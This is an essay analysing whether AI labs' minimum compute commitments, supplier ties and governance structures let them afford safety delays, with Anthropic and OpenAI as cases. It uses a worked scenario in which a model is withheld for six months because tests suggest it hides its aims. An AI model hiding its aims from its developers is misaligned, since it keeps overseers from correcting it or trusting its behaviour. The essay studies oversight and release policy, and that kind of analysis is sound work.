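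Anthropic recently lost sales over a safety measure. Mowshowitz lists the data retention it required for Claude Fable 5 among the reasons for what he considers a weak third quarter, along with customers' dislike of several Opus models and a strong new model from OpenAI. Revenue still grew by about 45% in that quarter, so the requirement can't have done great damage. Even so, Anthropic partly withdrew it after only three months.

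The cost of a delay also depends on whether the lab has spare chips. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, points out in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that Anthropic can't sell more if it lacks the capacity. If its data centres were already full of customers using older models, a new model would mostly replace existing sales, so a delay would cost little until customers began leaving for a better model elsewhere. But if Anthropic had just received chips ordered for the new model, it would have to pay for them during the delay and find another use for them. This is a real risk because Anthropic orders capacity well before it expects to need it.

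Releasing an unsafe model can cost money too. Rolfes warns investors that a failure by an autonomous agent could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of customers' trust, so a short delay that prevented a serious incident might pay for itself. But managers will usually give more attention to the sales a delay would lose next quarter, because they can estimate those fairly well and can hardly estimate the cost of an incident that may never happen.

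The argument therefore holds for long or repeated delays and for labs with little cash, but it is much weaker for a delay of a few months at Anthropic in late 2026.

### Other suppliers and other labs

A lab with several suppliers depends less on each one. Rolfes thinks Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller lab because it buys from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. If one of them threatened to withhold chips over a delayed model, Anthropic could move some of its work to another. But using more suppliers doesn't reduce the total bill, and a lab with three minimum commitments has to meet all three even in a bad year.

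The suppliers also depend on the lab. Amazon has more at stake as an investor in Anthropic than as its supplier, and SpaceX gets about a third of its revenue from the company. Both would probably let Anthropic pay some bills late rather than let it fail. However, a supplier that agrees to this can ask for something in return. When OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure in 2025, Microsoft obtained a promise of $250 billion in spending and longer rights to OpenAI's models. A lab that needed more time to pay might have to accept similar obligations, which would make its next delay even harder to afford.

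A harder objection is that competition would push the lab to release its models even if it owed its suppliers nothing. Fried and Reiter cite a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had changed its safety policy. The company had previously paused work on a model that could be dangerous, but it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic won't slow development unless the rest of the industry does too. He adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI.

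The effects of competition on a lab's decisions are hard to separate from those of its contracts, because labs sign the contracts in order to compete. Suppose the leading labs agreed to release no new models for a year and trusted one another to comply. None would lose ground to a rival, but each would still owe its suppliers the minimum payments. The labs would therefore have a financial reason to reject the agreement, as would the cloud companies that expected to sell the new models.

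A government-ordered pause might be easier on the labs than a voluntary one if their contracts excuse delays that the law requires. Competition probably puts more pressure on labs today than the contracts do. The best remedy for that is an agreement among the rivals, but large fixed payments make one harder to reach.

### When labs and their partners disagreed

The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 shows how little power formal control can give. On 17 November the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman, apparently in part because they thought he was selling products too quickly and telling them too little. Microsoft owned 49% of the for-profit company but had no vote on the decision. It publicly reaffirmed the partnership but, according to Fried and Reiter, privately pressed for Altman's return, as did Thrive Capital and other investors. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the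 directors they couldn't have a duty to let the company die. One of them answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission.

On 19 November the board appointed a new interim chief executive and stood by its decision to remove Altman. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had just announced that Altman would lead a research team there. The board then reversed its decision. Most of its members left, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

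The employees' threat to leave was decisive in defeating the board, but it was credible only because Microsoft, which had enough chips and rights to OpenAI's technology, was ready to hire them all. Microsoft's investment alone would probably not have been enough.

Fried and Reiter compare the crisis with a dispute at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In 2021 its independent directors tried to end sales in Israel and the territories it controls, against the wishes of the owner, Unilever. Unilever responded by giving the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream there. In both cases the directors had the authority to decide, but somebody else had the means to carry on without them.

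The crisis is weaker evidence about spending commitments, because they played no known part in it. Fried and Reiter also acknowledge that the directors may have dismissed Altman for reasons other than safety.

OpenAI's later negotiations with Microsoft show that a lab can regain freedom as it grows. Between January 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI ended Microsoft's exclusive rights to supply its computing and sell its models. It also took on large new spending commitments to Microsoft and Amazon, so it can now choose among suppliers but has less choice about how much to buy. Because the negotiations were about capacity and sales, they don't show how Microsoft would have responded to a delay on safety grounds.

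Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft made much of this history public, including Microsoft's early interest in the cloud revenue that OpenAI would bring. Gioino reports that former directors testified that Altman had misled them, and that a federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026. The verdict decided Musk's claims, so it is little help in judging whether OpenAI can refuse its partners. The testimony is more useful, because even directors with strong powers can't stop a risky test or release they don't know about.

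Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the best recent example of a lab restricting a model. On 7 April 2026, it released the model only to selected organisations because the model was good at hacking. That same spring, it took on its large minimum commitments to Google and Amazon. AWS offered the model on Bedrock from the first day, but only to approved customers. On 9 June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, on general sale.

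Anthropic's commitments therefore didn't prevent it from restricting a model for two months. It probably lost few sales, since the selected organisations could use the model and everyone else could still buy older ones, but it hasn't published an estimate. A model with a serious flaw in its aims might take much longer than two months to fix, and the lab might not be able to sell it to anyone in the meantime.

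The clouds' conduct during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is also relevant. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to give blanket permission for lawful uses of its models, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. It warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections.

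Amazon, Google and Microsoft all still sell Claude, even though they also sell cloud services to the Pentagon and so had a reason to distance themselves from Anthropic. Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in March, and Amazon bought about $5 billion in April. This is good evidence that partners with a large stake in a lab may stand by it when it refuses a powerful customer. It is weaker evidence that they would support a lab that delays a model for safety reasons, because a delay would reduce their own sales, whereas they could keep selling Claude to nearly everyone else during the Pentagon dispute.

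### A model held back for six months

Suppose Anthropic finishes its best model yet and withholds it for six months, because tests suggest that the model hides its aims. Anthropic continues to sell its older models. Suppose also that revenue would have grown 20% a quarter with the new model, from $17 billion, roughly the figure for the third quarter of 2026, but doesn't grow at all without it. During the delay Anthropic would lose

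($20.4 billion + $24.5 billion) − ($17 billion + $17 billion) = $10.9 billion.

If growth then resumed at 20%, Anthropic would still be six months behind. By the end of the first year, it would have lost

$109.6 billion − $78.9 billion = $30.7 billion

in revenue, or about 12% of the $249 billion in cash. This is a fairly pessimistic estimate, because Anthropic could improve its older models in the meantime.

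Its known contracts and funding agreements would respond to the delay in different ways.

| Agreement | What happens during the delay |
|---|---|
| Minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Anthropic still has to pay them |
| SpaceX capacity | Either company can cancel with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end |
| Broadcom's chip rent | Anthropic can pay with notes at 9% interest, or 13% in a breach period |
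| Google's remaining funding, up to $10 billion | Google can postpone it if Anthropic misses revenue targets |
| Amazon's remaining funding, up to $15 billion | Continues if Anthropic reaches the milestones for computing capacity |
| AMD's remaining funding, up to $2.5 billion | Continues if Anthropic keeps receiving and deploying AMD's chips |

Google's funding is the most exposed to a fall in sales, but losing all of it would reduce Anthropic's cash by only about 4%. The November share sales weakened this kind of pressure. Zinner explains that Google and the chipmaker AMD paid $12.5 billion at once that they would otherwise have provided later, and only if Anthropic met their conditions. Zinner also notes that the existence of these contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

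If Anthropic instead withheld the model for two years, on the same assumptions, it would lose about $201 billion in revenue over that time. That is about 18 times the loss during a six-month delay, although the delay is only four times as long. By then the fixed payments would threaten the company's survival, and Anthropic would need help from its suppliers or investors.

No cloud partner is publicly known to have the right to demand a new model by a certain date, but a partnership agreement could still restrict how a lab releases a model after delaying it. A cautious lab might want to start with its own service, where it can investigate misuse and withdraw the model at once. The FTC found at least one agreement that effectively prevented a lab from launching a model through its own API before it was on the partner's cloud. A lab with such an agreement would need its partner's permission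 to release the model on its own service first.

Amazon, Google and the public shareholders couldn't overrule Anthropic's decision to delay, but Anthropic's board could reverse a delay that the managers had ordered. Shareholders could sue, but it would be hard to win because Delaware law protects the directors of a public benefit corporation if their decision was informed and disinterested, and if at least some people of sound judgement would have approved it.

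In a harder case, the founders who run Anthropic want to release the model, and the four directors elected by the trust vote to wait. Those directors have a majority, so they would win at first. The founders would then need the employees' support to overrule the trust. The employees' votes would be hard to predict. They also own shares and might want the model released, but some joined Anthropic because of its position on safety.

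At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could order the delay itself, and the company's directors would not be allowed to weigh lost profits against it. The attorneys general might intervene if the committee failed to do its duty, though Fried and Reiter doubt that state officials have the will or resources to supervise OpenAI effectively. The committee would also have to consider whether key engineers would take the work to another company, as they threatened to do in 2023.

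The money's effect on OpenAI's independence is harder to assess. Amazon has already paid its full $50 billion investment, so it can't withhold any of it. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed most of the terms on which it could postpone or end its payments for computing.

### Ways to make a delay easier

A contract clause that excused safety delays would most directly address the problem of fixed payments. Requiring disclosure of secret terms would be cheaper and easier, but would not reduce what a lab owes. Public computing capacity would take the longest to build and would probably help outside researchers more than the labs.

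A safety clause could let a lab postpone part of its minimum payment and would extend any funding deadlines by the same period. Google's minimum for Anthropic averages about $16.5 billion a year. Suppose Anthropic could pay half of one year's minimum six months late, at the 9% rate in Broadcom's notes. The extra cost would be about

$8.25 billion × 0.09 / 2 ≈ $0.37 billion.

That is a small price for six months of testing. Google would have to pay for its data centres in the meantime, but it could rent the unused chips to someone else if demand was strong. The FTC staff found that one cloud company already expected to do this if a lab failed.

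The difficult part is defining a safety delay. A lab with disappointing sales would be tempted to announce one, and the supplier would suspect a trick even when the danger was real. Microsoft and OpenAI had a similar problem with their AGI clause, which let one company make a declaration that could cost the other a lot of money. An outside evaluator could confirm the reason for the delay. The clause could also require the lab to withhold the model from every customer and limit the delay to, say, six months. A lab that needed longer would have to negotiate, but not in the first weeks of a crisis.

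Anthropic's share offering has already improved disclosure. In early October 2026 the LessWrong contributor loops complained that the trust's governing agreement was secret. Later that month Anthropic filed its trust and founder agreements with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but it kept chip prices and the targets for Google's and Amazon's funding secret. According to Rijo, Anthropic relied on a rule that lets companies omit information if they treat it as private or confidential and it isn't important to investors.

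Anthropic has a good reason to hide its chip prices, because other suppliers could use them in negotiations. The case for hiding the funding conditions is weaker. If investors and regulators knew the revenue targets, they could work out whether a six-month delay would cost Anthropic any of Google's money. A rule could require companies to publish the conditions that trigger or postpone funding while keeping prices secret. It would also have to apply to private companies to include OpenAI.

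Public computing capacity means data centres that a government pays for and makes available to researchers. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, less than half a percent of Anthropic's estimated computing power at the end of 2025. Capacity on that scale could help independent researchers test a model that a lab was withholding from release. It couldn't run Claude for Anthropic's customers or replace a cloud company that was in dispute with the lab. For that, a government would have to spend something comparable to Anthropic's annual bill of about $70 billion.

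A lab that relied on public chips would also depend on the government that owned them. The Pentagon dispute shows the danger. In February the American government stopped buying from Anthropic because the company would not drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the government had owned Anthropic's data centres, it could also have threatened to take away the company's computing power.
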